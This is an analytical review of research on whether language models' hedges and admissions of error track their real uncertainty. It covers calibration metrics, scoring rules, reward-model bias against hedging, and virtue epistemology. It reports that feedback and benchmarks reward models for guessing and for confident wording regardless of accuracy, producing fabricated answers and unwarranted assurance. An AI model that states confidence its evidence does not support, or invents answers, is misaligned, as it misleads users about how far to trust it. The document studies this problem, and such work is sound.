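# Performed and functional epistemic virtue in language models trained on feedback

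## What it means for a hedge or an admission of error to do work

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often sound careful. They may soften a claim, warn the reader about the limits of an answer, concede a mistake, or stop to check their own work. Philosophers count such habits in people among the epistemic virtues, the traits of a good thinker, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies one of them, intellectual humility, to language models. But developers train these models partly on feedback that rewards some answers over others, and a model may sound careful only because the feedback happened to reward a careful tone. Readers are unlikely to notice this, and *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* argues that they take such a model's hedges for reports of belief.

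Suppose two models answer the same list of history questions, and both give the date of a treaty as "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912." The selective model hedges like this only on questions it tends to miss, while the uniform model hedges on every question, including the ones it never gets wrong. Nobody could tell the two apart from that single answer, but the difference is plain over a hundred answers. A reader can use the selective model's hedges to decide which dates to look up. The uniform model's hedges don't help with this because they appear on every answer.

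Four displays are at issue. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I may be wrong". A caveat is a warning added to an answer, for instance that some advice may not suit every patient. An admission of error is a statement that an earlier claim was wrong, often made after a user objects. A reconsideration is a phrase that signals a second look, such as "wait, let me check that". It typically appears in a reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they answer.

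A hedge or an admission of error is performed if it appears whether or not the model is uncertain or mistaken, and if deleting it would change only the wording. It is functional if it varies with the chance of error, depends on an internal signal of that chance, and affects what the model or its reader does. Neither term implies anything about sincerity or inner experience.

Human hedging is an awkward standard for judging a model's hedges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. So people who say "I think" are not always expressing doubt, and models learned the phrase from them.

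Close reading can't show whether a hedge does work either. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) sorted expressions of doubt in 225 argumentative essays into "genuine" markers (a modal verb such as "might", a pointer to evidence) and "performed" ones, which only gesture at complexity. The 75 essays by language models had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate for human experts (0.057) and other human writers (0.058). This is a finding about style, because Bakhshi did not test whether the markers sat on weaker claims. Nor did the study formally check the reliability of the machine annotation against human coders. A "might" in every sentence would count as genuine under Bakhshi's classification but as performed under the definitions above. The human experts staged self-corrections ("or rather, ...") more than twice as often as the models did.

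### How a model comes by its careful phrases

Language models are first trained to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and they learn facts along with people's ways of talking about them. This training alone, without any reward, may be enough to produce hedges that don't reflect what a model knows. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that used more markers of uncertainty on familiar kinds of question (a mean of 8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The researchers attribute this to officials in the old texts, who open with the formula "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident answer. On this account, the model learned to express humility on questions that resembled its texts, but it had no such formula for other questions and made up answers to them, rarely expressing doubt. The comparison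 rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

After learning to predict text, a model goes through post-training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. Then the model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a reward model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Many now add a stage in which a program checks the outcome, such as the result of a sum or whether some code runs, and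 the model earns reward for passing.

The feedback used to train a model can involve few people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) documents the pipeline for OLMo 3, which is trained by imitation, then by direct preference optimization, then on checked answers. In 125,000 of its preference pairs, the "better" answer is the one from a large model and the "worse" answer is the one from a small model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

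The standard training recipe rewards the model's text, and nobody checks its internal state at any stage. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes. A hedge that the model picked up from human writing will therefore become more or less common depending on how it scores. It might score well because graders like the tone, or because it reduces the penalty for a wrong answer. In the second case, training pushes hedges towards the places where the model makes errors. We cannot tell which of these happened just from knowing that a model learned its hedges from feedback.

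### Four questions to ask of any display

The definition of "functional" contains three conditions, and a fourth question concerns how far they reach.

1. Does the display track error?
2. Does it depend on an internal signal?
3. Does it change what happens next?
4. Does it hold up on new questions and under different incentives?

Tracking is the easiest to check, though the answer is seldom a clear yes or no. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), without asking them to state their confidence. Each question appeared once in full and once with its main referent missing. The models were wrong in 64.0% of the answers they hedged and 40.2% of those they didn't. Hedges therefore carried some information about errors, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The models were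 instructed to give accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters also agreed only moderately at first on how uncertain an answer sounded, then perfectly after re-reading the definitions and scoring that column again, which suggests that the category is less clear-cut than the final figures make it look.

A model's hedges can track its errors without much self-knowledge if it follows a rule such as "hedge when the question contains a rare name". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives this rule as an example of how a model might mimic the style of doubt without sensing its own state, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that such heuristics can produce good scores on tests of self-knowledge. Because the rule would also run on the model's internal computations, the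 internal signal has to be defined more narrowly, as a state that carries information about this model's own chance of being right and that changes the wording when it changes. Some evidence suggests that models often lack such a signal. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own, as one would expect if the estimate were based on the question and not on the model's own state. However, models that miss the same questions would show a similar pattern even if each had a real signal, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

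A hedge or an admission of error must also affect the model's conduct or the reader. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, the assessment of one's own thinking, from control, the use of that assessment to decide what to do. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, reports that models can often predict their own success better than chance, but that this information frequently fails to change their strategy. Suppose the selective model is filling in a visa form, writes "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912", then enters 1912 and submits. The hedge tracked error and may have come from a real signal, but it didn't change what the model did. A person reading the hedge might still have caught the problem, which is why the definition also counts effects on the reader. An effect is not enough by itself, because hedges on every answer could lead readers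 to distrust correct ones, and a reconsideration could lead a model to abandon a right answer.

A display may also pass all of these tests on trivia and fail them on medicine. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the internal confidence behind each hedging phrase for 13 models on 11 sets of questions, counting a model as confident when repeated samples did not contradict its answer. They then used each phrase's average to predict the confidence behind it in new answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within the same kind of task and by 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. For GPT-5 the error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its phrases all reflected nearly the same level of confidence, which made that confidence easy to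 predict. Hedges may also change with incentives, disappearing when a grader gives no credit for doubt or multiplying when a user sounds annoyed.

"Performed" and "functional" are two ends of a range, because a display of epistemic virtue can meet one criterion but not another, and can meet a criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Most real cases will fall between the two ends.

### Calibration error and AUROC

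Researchers usually measure tracking with confidence scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two models from the opening example state a percentage instead of a phrase, and that both give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong.

| Answer | Result | Uniform model's confidence | Selective model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 90% |
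| 3 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 90% |

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. It is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, taken over groups of answers with the same stated confidence and weighted by group size. The uniform model gives all ten answers at 70% confidence and gets seven right, so its calibration error is zero. The selective model gets six of its seven answers at 90% confidence right (86%), a gap of about 4 points, and one of its three answers at 60% confidence right (33%), a gap of about 27 points. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 4.3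 + 0.3 × 26.7, or 11 points.

By this measure the uniform model is perfect, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check because it gives them all the same confidence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs here. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average score. The uniform model ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the value for chance. The selective model scores 1 on 12 pairs, ½ on 8 and 0 on one, for an AUROC of 16/21, or 0.76. Someone who double-checks only the answers to which the selective model gives less than 80% confidence will check three answers and catch two of the three mistakes.

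Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, draws the same contrast with two hypothetical models and concludes that the usual calibration metric gives the wrong one the better score. Calibration still matters. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration makes a user misread a confidence score, while a score that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones gives the user no information. Poor calibration is the less serious fault because relabelling can correct it. Changing the selective model's "90%" to 86% and its "60%" to 33% removes its calibration error on these ten answers and leaves its AUROC unchanged, but no relabelling can make a constant 70% informative.

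An AUROC of 0.76 is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 where Yona and colleagues find that most published values for factual questions fall. They simulated a nearly perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted had an AUROC of only 0.56.

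All such figures depend on correct marking. Cacioli revised an earlier version of his results because the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly where the answer was part of a longer sentence. After the marks were corrected, the AUROC for Mistral-7B dropped from 0.86 to 0.79.

### Faithful expression

Calibration and AUROC both compare confidence with the facts. One can also compare a model's words with the model. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define a score for this. Ask the same question another 20 times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If 8 of them contradict "1912", the model's internal confidence in 1912 is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Next, estimate how likely a reader would think the claim on the wording alone, which they call its decisiveness.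 For a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

If a model's internal confidence is 0.6 and its answer, "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912", leaves a reader 0.6 confident, it scores 1, the maximum. A flat "It was 1912", which might leave the reader 0.95 confident, scores 0.65. The measure penalizes needless hedging as well as missing hedges. A model that never hedges would still do well whenever it happened to be confident, so the score is also averaged evenly over all levels of internal confidence. On that average, a model that is always decisive gets about 0.5.

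Decisiveness is the weak point because readers interpret the same hedge differently. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%.

An answer can be entirely faithful to a model's internal confidence and still be false. If the treaty dates from 1913 and all 20 repeats give 1912, "It was 1912" is such an answer. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can correct. They consider faithful expression more attainable than accuracy because a model needs access only to its own state, not to the truth. That seems right, but it also means that a faithful hedge is only as useful to a reader as the internal confidence behind it.

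Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the words depend on an internal signal. A rare name in the question might make the model's answers vary when the question is repeated, and separately trigger a learned habit of hedging. The wording would then match the model's internal confidence without either causing the other. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the internal signal while keeping the question the same, and check whether the wording changes too.

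## What human and automated feedback rewards

The treaty question can also show which habits of hedging post-training strengthens. The model's best guess is 1912, which has probability p of being right, and the model can give that date or write "I don't know". Which response scores higher on average depends on the scoring rule.

### When the grader knows the answer

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better even when p is 1%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. Each question has an answer that earns the point, so at least one answer must have a chance above zero of earning it, and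 abstaining never earns it.

Kalai and colleagues also audited ten influential benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields, and SWE-bench, where a model succeeds if its repairs to real software pass the tests. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

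Developers compete on benchmark scores, even though a benchmark is not itself a training signal. Training against a program that checks the outcome has a similar structure when it rewards passing and gives no reward for failing. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

Right-or-wrong marking discourages hedging less than it discourages abstaining. A grading program that checks only the date gives "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" the same mark as "It was 1912". Because the hedge doesn't affect the mark, whatever hedging habit the model already had can survive this kind of training.

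A penalty for errors changes the sums. Some school and university entrance exams have used one, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do the same. The question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. "I don't know" now pays on the questions that the model is likely to get wrong and nowhere else. The threshold has to appear in the question, because a model that must guess the penalty can't tell how cautious to be.

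This rule rewards a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer. A squared-error score, also called the Brier score, rewards a graded statement of confidence. The model states a probability q that its answer is right, then loses (1 − q)² points if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. Its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on p, the probability that the answer is right. The model's choice of q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. Reporting p therefore gives the lowest expected loss. If a model has a 60% chance of being right but reports 95%, its expected loss rises by about 0.12.

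Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration error lacks this property, since a model can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as the uniform model did. The selective model does better on the squared-error score, with an average loss of 0.175 against 0.21 for the uniform model.

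Squared error can't be the whole reward, because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence in it gets no penalty. A developer also has to reward correct answers. These calculations show which behaviour gets the most reward, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn it. A rule such as "hedge on rare names" could get much of the same reward.

### When the grader can't check

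All three rules assume that the grader knows the correct answer. A person comparing two answers about an obscure treaty often doesn't know which is correct, and a reward model trained on that person's choices may be little better at judging them.

Suppose that adding a hedge changes the grader's score by R points when the answer is right and by W points when it is wrong. Hedging then changes the expected score by

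pR + (1 − p)W.

A grader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to treat hedges on both alike, so R and W are the same number, b, and the expression reduces to b whatever the value of p. Hedging then raises the reward on every answer if b is positive and lowers it on every answer if b is negative. Depending on the grader's taste, a model can therefore learn to hedge every answer or none, and in both cases a reader can't use the wording to judge whether to trust the date.

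Selective hedging is the best strategy only if W is positive and R is negative. With W = 3 and R = −1, for example, a hedge raises the expected score when p is below 75% and lowers it above that. The penalty for hedging on right answers is needed, though it may seem unfair when the hedge is honest, because without it a model could gain points by hedging every answer and never lose any.

In real training, feedback can teach a model to add caveats on some topics and not others, because graders can at least see the topic. If a grader likes caveats on medical answers and dislikes them on history answers, the model will learn to add them to medical answers, including answers to easy questions. Those caveats track error only to the extent that the model is worse at medicine than at history.

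The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also softens the effect. With it in place, the best response to a fixed bonus for hedging is to multiply the odds of hedging by the same factor on every question. If a model starts out hedging on 40% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones (invented figures), a bonus that multiplies the odds by 20 raises these rates to 93% and 69%. A penalty for hedging that divides the odds by 20 lowers them to about 3% and 0.6%. In both cases the model still hedges more often on hard questions. After the bonus, though, a hedge is only a weak sign of trouble because most easy answers have one too. After the penalty, the few remaining hedges are still good warnings, but about 97% of answers to hard questions have none.

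### What audits of graders have found

Researchers can estimate the signs of R and W by giving a grader the same answer with and without a hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early audit of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The prompts asked for the capitals of countries, and the reward model scored only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Correctness can't explain these differences, since the openings contained no answer.

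Zhou and colleagues traced the bias to the preference data behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the annotators showed a mild dislike of hedging but no preference for certainty. The gap in hedging is small and has another possible explanation. Writers may hedge more when their answers are weaker, and annotators might then reject those answers because they are weak, not because they hedge. The test on bare openings rules this out for the reward model, but no comparable test rules it out for the annotators.

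A dislike of hedges in feedback matters because a model that learns to drop them will sound confident to most readers, even if it never claims to be sure. In an experiment with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues showed people trivia questions with the start of an AI's reply and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer roughly 90% of the time.

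Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence instead of phrasing. They took pairs of responses, one better ("chosen") and one worse ("rejected"), and added a line with a random confidence score out of 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, whether the response was chosen or rejected. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one the low score, the reward models scored the worse response higher far more often than they did without confidence scores. This is close to the fixed bonus in the derivation, since claiming high confidence raised the reward for good and bad answers alike.

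The corrections that Leng and colleagues devised try to give the bonus different signs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted score = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the response's score with its confidence statement removed, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and claiming 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the signs flip. Both corrections lowered calibration error in the two small models trained with them.

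The adjusted score is linear in s, so the highest-scoring report is always complete confidence or none, even for a model that is 60% sure. The squared-error score avoids this problem. Neither correction uses the true answers, so both tie confidence to what the reward model or the annotators rated highly. Where they rate a fluent error highly, the model would learn to be confident about it.

Reward models have improved a good deal since then, but the bias against hedging has persisted. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of which scored close to the best available on a standard benchmark. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions with known answers. By their standard, an unbiased reward model would rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right,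 hedged wrong and plain wrong answers. In terms of the derivation, R should not be positive and W should not be negative.

W was negative in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, meaning that the reward models preferred the plain version of a wrong answer to the hedged one. Hedging a right answer also made the models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to pick it over a plain wrong one.

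Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They averaged the activations for each version and took the difference as a direction associated with hedging. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each answer's activations before the model computed its score. The table gives the results, with the last two columns averaged over the four question sets.

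| Reward model | Points lost by hedging a right answer, before | After correction | Hedged version preferred when the answer is wrong, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |

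The first row is the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had probed, and its penalty for hedging is the smallest of the five. That doesn't mean it scores hedged answers more fairly, because it chose between right and wrong answers at about the rate of chance even without hedges and so had little accuracy to lose. The newer models are far more accurate without hedges, and hedging lowers their accuracy more.

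The corrected version of a reward model still preferred plain wording on questions where the reward model could already pick out the right answer, but it usually preferred hedged wording on questions where the reward model couldn't. This is close to the pattern that would teach selective hedging, except that it depends on which questions the reward model can get right, and the model in training may get different ones right. The rewarded hedges will warn readers about the trained model's errors only if the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

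Average accuracy on a broader benchmark stayed at 70.1% after the correction, so removing the hedging direction did little damage to the reward models' other judgments. A similar correction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") was less reliable. Before this correction, the confidence label a reward model preferred correlated at most 0.35 with whether the model could identify the right answer. Applying the correction at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for high confidence evidently carried some information, which the correction removed along with the bias.

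Fein and colleagues used a single hedging phrase and mostly questions with checkable answers, and did not train a language model on the corrected scores to see how it would hedge. Their results show what these graders reward on such questions, but not how much of any chatbot's behaviour comes from those rewards.

Some graders do reward caution. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one question set, the only exception among the 20 combinations. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a social bias benchmark in which the correct answer to many questions is "I don't know". One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. "I don't know" deserves credit there because the question gives no grounds for any other answer, but a model trained only on such questions could learn to abstain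 whenever a question mentions religion. None of these audits tested caveats such as "see a doctor", which graders might like for reasons unrelated to the chance of error. The evidence that current reward models penalize hedges on factual questions therefore doesn't extend to every kind of caution.

### The manner of justified belief without the justification

*The Polite Liar* argues that feedback of this kind produces speech that sounds like justified belief but lacks the justification. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It assumes that we can ask whether a model's statement has adequate support without deciding whether the model believes anything. For example, a model with no access to tracking data may sound as if it has evidence when it tells a user that, based on typical shipping times, a parcel should arrive in three to five business days.

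The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech meant to make an impression, without regard for whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* extends the term from human speakers to any process that rewards statements for convincing an audience, regardless of their accuracy. On this view, preference training is such a process because raters respond to fluency, helpfulness and tone, and truth itself contributes nothing to the training signal.

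The argument holds even if the model is right. Suppose the parcel does arrive on the fourth day. The model would have given the same assured reply if the courier had lost it, so its assurance was not based on evidence. The same objection applies to modest language. If raters like a humble tone, a model will learn to write "I may be wrong", and will do so just as readily when it has good reason to be sure.

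Preference training can reward truth, so "truth carries no gradient" is too strong as a general description. On school maths problems, the four newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 75% to 85% of the time, so a model trained on their scores would be rewarded for getting the answer right. The argument still holds if we limit it to how answers are worded. The same reward models gave lower scores for most hedges, whether the answer was right or wrong, so they rewarded accuracy but gave very little reward for matching the wording to the evidence.

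*The Polite Liar* proposes rewarding "I don't know" when the model's confidence is low. That condition is essential, because if developers simply taught raters to value humility, raters would reward hedging instead of penalizing it, and the model would hedge even when it had good reason to be confident. A rater who sees only the text can't apply the condition. Applying it requires someone in the process to know either the right answer or how likely the model was to reach it.

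### Whether a habit's origin settles its function

People also learn to hedge by being corrected. A junior doctor who states diagnoses too firmly starts to say "probably" after a senior colleague has corrected her enough times. Her "probably" is meaningful if she says it about the doubtful cases and orders more tests when she does, even if she learned it to avoid criticism. By the same reasoning, a model's hedges could be functional even though reward produced all of them.

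A defender of *The Polite Liar* can answer that the two kinds of correction differ. The senior colleague has seen the scan, so the junior doctor gets into trouble mainly when she is confident and wrong. In the terms used above, her W is positive, and if her colleague also loses patience when she dithers over obvious cases, her R is negative. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that exams also tend to reward guessing but are a small part of human learning. A person who invents birthdays will soon be embarrassed, whereas a model that invents them in training may meet only graders who don't know the birthdays either.

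This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't separate people from models. An employee whose boss enjoys deference gets the same bonus for a modest tone whether or not the work is sound, and may well end up saying "I could be wrong" in every meeting. Developers can also train a model against an answer key and penalize its errors. The relevant difference is whether correction depends on the speaker being right.

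A habit's origin is evidence about its function, and sometimes strong evidence. If all of a model's hedges came from graders who liked the tone and couldn't check the facts, we should expect most of them to be performed. That expectation could still be wrong, because the starting model may have hedged selectively, and a fixed bonus for hedging would leave traces of that pattern. A hedge can also acquire a use that graders didn't reward. A model reads its own text as it writes, so writing "I'm not certain" about a date might make it more likely to look the date up next. Good feedback doesn't prove that hedges are functional either, since a model can satisfy an accurate grader by hedging on rare names. Determining which of these happened requires examining the trained model.

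### Two accounts of intellectual virtue

Even if the selective model's hedges turn out to track its errors, philosophers would disagree about whether the model has an intellectual virtue, because they disagree about what such virtues are.

Reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa count any stable disposition that reliably leads to truth as an intellectual virtue. Good eyesight and a good memory qualify, although nobody acquires them by caring about the truth. On this account, it doesn't matter how the selective model learned to hedge. If it hedges mostly on answers that are wrong, and continues to do so on new questions, its disposition is a virtue to that extent, and the uniform model's is not. A reliabilist would want to know how often the selective model's hedges fall on errors, and would worry if they did so on trivia questions but not on medical ones.

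Responsibilists think of intellectual virtues as character traits, such as humility, carefulness and courage. A person with these traits wants to get things right and deserves credit for acting on that desire. Linda Zagzebski, one of the philosophers that *The Polite Liar* draws on, requires both this motive and reliable success. The selective model may succeed reliably, but however high its AUROC, it is not humble on her account unless it also cares about being right.

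The two accounts also disagree about people. A conscientious student might worry about error but be unable to tell which of her answers are weak, and so hedge on all of them. A responsibilist who puts most weight on motive might admire her effort, but a reliabilist would see no more virtue in her hedges than in the uniform model's. Zagzebski would call neither the student nor the selective model virtuous, because the student lacks success and the model lacks a motive.

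*The Polite Liar* takes its account of humility from responsibilists but applies it to machines only as a "functional" disposition in their output. This leaves out motive, the distinctive part of the responsibilist theory. A reliabilist could also accept the remaining requirement, that a model express no more confidence than its evidence supports.

The demand is close to faithful expression. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions, each with perfectly calibrated 70% confidence, but introduces every answer with a flat "The answer is". Readers who believe it will be wrong 30% of the time, with no warning.

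The three conditions for a functional display don't include motive, so they fit the reliabilist account better, though they require more than reliability. Experiments can test all three, but passing results wouldn't satisfy a responsibilist who holds that humility requires caring about the truth, because a model could meet every condition and it would still be unclear whether it cares about anything.

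## Whether expressed confidence matches accuracy after post-training

To test whether the selective model is reliable in the reliabilist's sense, we would compare how often it is right when it sounds sure with how often it is right when it doesn't. Researchers have made many comparisons of this kind, but they don't all measure the same kind of confidence. One kind is the probability the model computes for each word it might write next, which shows anyone with access to it how likely the model was to answer "1912". Another is the percentage the model states when a user asks how sure it is. A third is the wording of the answer itself, such as an unprompted "I think" before the date.

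A model's answer probability, stated confidence and wording can differ. For example, a model might assign 1912 a probability of 0.6, output "95%" when asked for its confidence, and otherwise write "It was 1912" without hedging. Most users never see the answer probability, which is a form of internal confidence. They see the wording and, if they ask for it, the stated confidence.

### Answer probabilities

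The usual references for the claim that post-training harms calibration are a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) summarize the finding that models trained only to predict text generally give well-calibrated answer probabilities, and that post-training makes their calibration worse. They also point out that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in the chat format, where markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so the format itself might have caused the poor calibration.

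To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each before and after post-training. They recorded the probability that each model gave to options A, B, C and D on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average calibration error rose from 6 points before post-training to 19 afterwards without the chat format and 22 with it. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase, although it also made the models more accurate. The effect varied widely between models, with the error rising from 6 points to 11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 in Gemma 3 4B.

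Post-training has several stages, and this comparison does not separate them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied one stage, training on checked answers, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They further trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, on maths problems with a reward for correct answers only. On problems from a 2024 contest, the model's mean confidence, computed from the probabilities of the text it wrote, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model had become almost equally confident in all its answers.

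A reward for correct answers would push confidence up. If 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer, raising that share increases its average reward, up to a maximum at 100%, and keeping some probability on other answers earns nothing. This does no harm on the training problem, where the answer is right, but on a new problem the model may commit just as fully to a wrong answer. A mixture of different correct solutions would earn the same reward as a single one, so Ma and colleagues overstate the argument when they claim that the reward is highest only when all the probability is on one worked solution. But those solutions all end in a correct answer, so the argument still explains growing confidence in answers.

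A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. As Qwen3-8B's confidence rose, its accuracy on five sets of contest problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and its calibration error fell from 31 points to 25. Ma and colleagues also report a second measure, limited to the confidence levels at which the model was overconfident, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their printed formula, this measure can't exceed the ordinary calibration error, but it does, so they must have computed it some other way, and the rise is hard to interpret.

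The loss of discrimination is clearer, with the AUROC of the model's answer probabilities falling from 0.80 to 0.75. After training, the model was right more often, but its confidence was a slightly worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. Relabelling can't repair this loss. It might repair much of the damage in the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but they report calibration error and squared error, not AUROC, so we don't know how well those models' probabilities still ranked their answers.

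### Stated numbers

If post-training makes a model's answer probabilities less well calibrated, one can ask it to state its confidence as a number instead. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in models that had gone through preference training, these stated numbers were better calibrated than the answer probabilities. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence on this point as conflicting, and in Qwen3-8B the stated numbers were worse than the answer probabilities. After the extra training on checked answers, the calibration error of the stated numbers fell from 44 to 37 points, but their AUROC also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53, which is barely above chance.

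Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made stated percentages less accurate too, raising the average calibration error from 39 points to 61 in the chat format. The study's design inflates the 61-point error because the researchers asked each model about all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every option would be off by 65 points. So these figures show that the models fail to reject wrong options put to them, but not how well a model rates the answers it would choose.

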